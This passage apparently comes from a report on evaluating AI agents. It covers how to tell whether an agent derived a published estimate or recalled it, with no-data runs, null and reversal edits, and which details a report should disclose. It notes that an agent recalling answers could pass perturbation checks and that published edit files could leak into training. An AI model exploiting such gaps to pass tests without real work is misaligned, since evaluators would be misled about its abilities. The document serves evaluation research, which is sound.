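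The third difference is whether the answer has to come from running code. The agents in the social-science benchmark could get the published number by running the original code, so their scores were poor evidence of whether they had recalled it. Alizadeh and colleagues also dropped results that changed between runs of the original code, such as a coefficient that came out as 0.43, 0.40 and 0.41. Those results would have helped detect recall, because an agent that kept returning the exact published figure would have stood out.

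In the biology questions, the agent could choose an option regardless of what its code printed. On four genetics problems with synthetic data, the Claude agents had to estimate quantities and had no published answer to remember. When the data was edited, their answers changed correctly 53% of the time. Two runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so the agents followed the edits about as well as their own inconsistency allowed. Biology itself therefore doesn't explain the high scores without data.

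The bus-pass case falls between the two studies. The target is an exact number from a paper that few people cite, which makes recall less likely. But the agent writes its own code, so a vague memory could influence the analysis more than it could if the agent ran the paper's scripts.

### What a report should disclose

For the bus-pass case, a reader would need to know:

- **Model version and cut-off:** the exact model, the date of each run, and the source for the January 2026 cut-off.
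- **Materials given:** the data, codebook and methods description, and what the tester removed.
- **Access rules:** no web access, and which folders the agent could open.
- **Logs:** the full transcript and a record of every file opened.
- **No-data results:** the prompt, the number of attempts and every answer, including the guess of 3 points.
- **Edits tried:** the null and reversal edits, how the tester checked them, and any version that the tester discarded.
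- **Failed runs:** crashes, contaminated runs and runs that gave another estimate.
- **Strength of the claim:** "The agent probably derived the estimate, with odds of 9 to 43 to 1 under the stated assumptions." This is a claim about the agent, and doesn't show that bus passes help people find work.

Existing standards cover much of this list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version and provider, and document the settings they tried and discarded. It excludes evaluations of agents and refers readers to other guidance for them, though it says many of its practices still apply. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for developers' reports on their models, covers prompts, tools and resource limits. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sets out a reporting framework that includes commitments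 made before the evaluation, logs and patterns of failure.

Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST does cover agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the January 2026 draft, which has a section on analysing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to release transcripts and qualify claims, and recommends that evaluators report how results vary between runs and under changed conditions. Like null edits, the changes it describes, such as rewording the prompt or reordering the data fields, are meant to leave the right answer unchanged, so an agent that recalls its answers could pass every such test.

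Published papers often omit even basic information. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclosed the benchmark, the software around the model, the model settings, the costs and the reasons for failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and none reported what the runs cost. One person scored every paper once, so the exact average may not be reliable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat contamination as a separate problem, so a paper could score 1 without reporting a no-data run or an edit.

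They also ask for the date of each run. The system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) goes a little further and records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported.

Evaluators need to explain failed runs as well as count them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites studies in which tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks. If the agent had failed to follow the reversal because a software package crashed, the failure would not have been evidence of recall.

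Zhang and Li come closest to covering the two missing items. They recommend reporting the no-data score beside ordinary accuracy and supplying each question with checked withdrawal and reversal edits. However, later models may train on those files if all of them are published. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, recommends that evaluators hold back part of their test data for this reason. It also recommends that they declare conflicts of interest, which belongs on the list above. In the bus-pass case, the tester could publish the method and results of each edit and give the edited files only to reviewers who need to check them.
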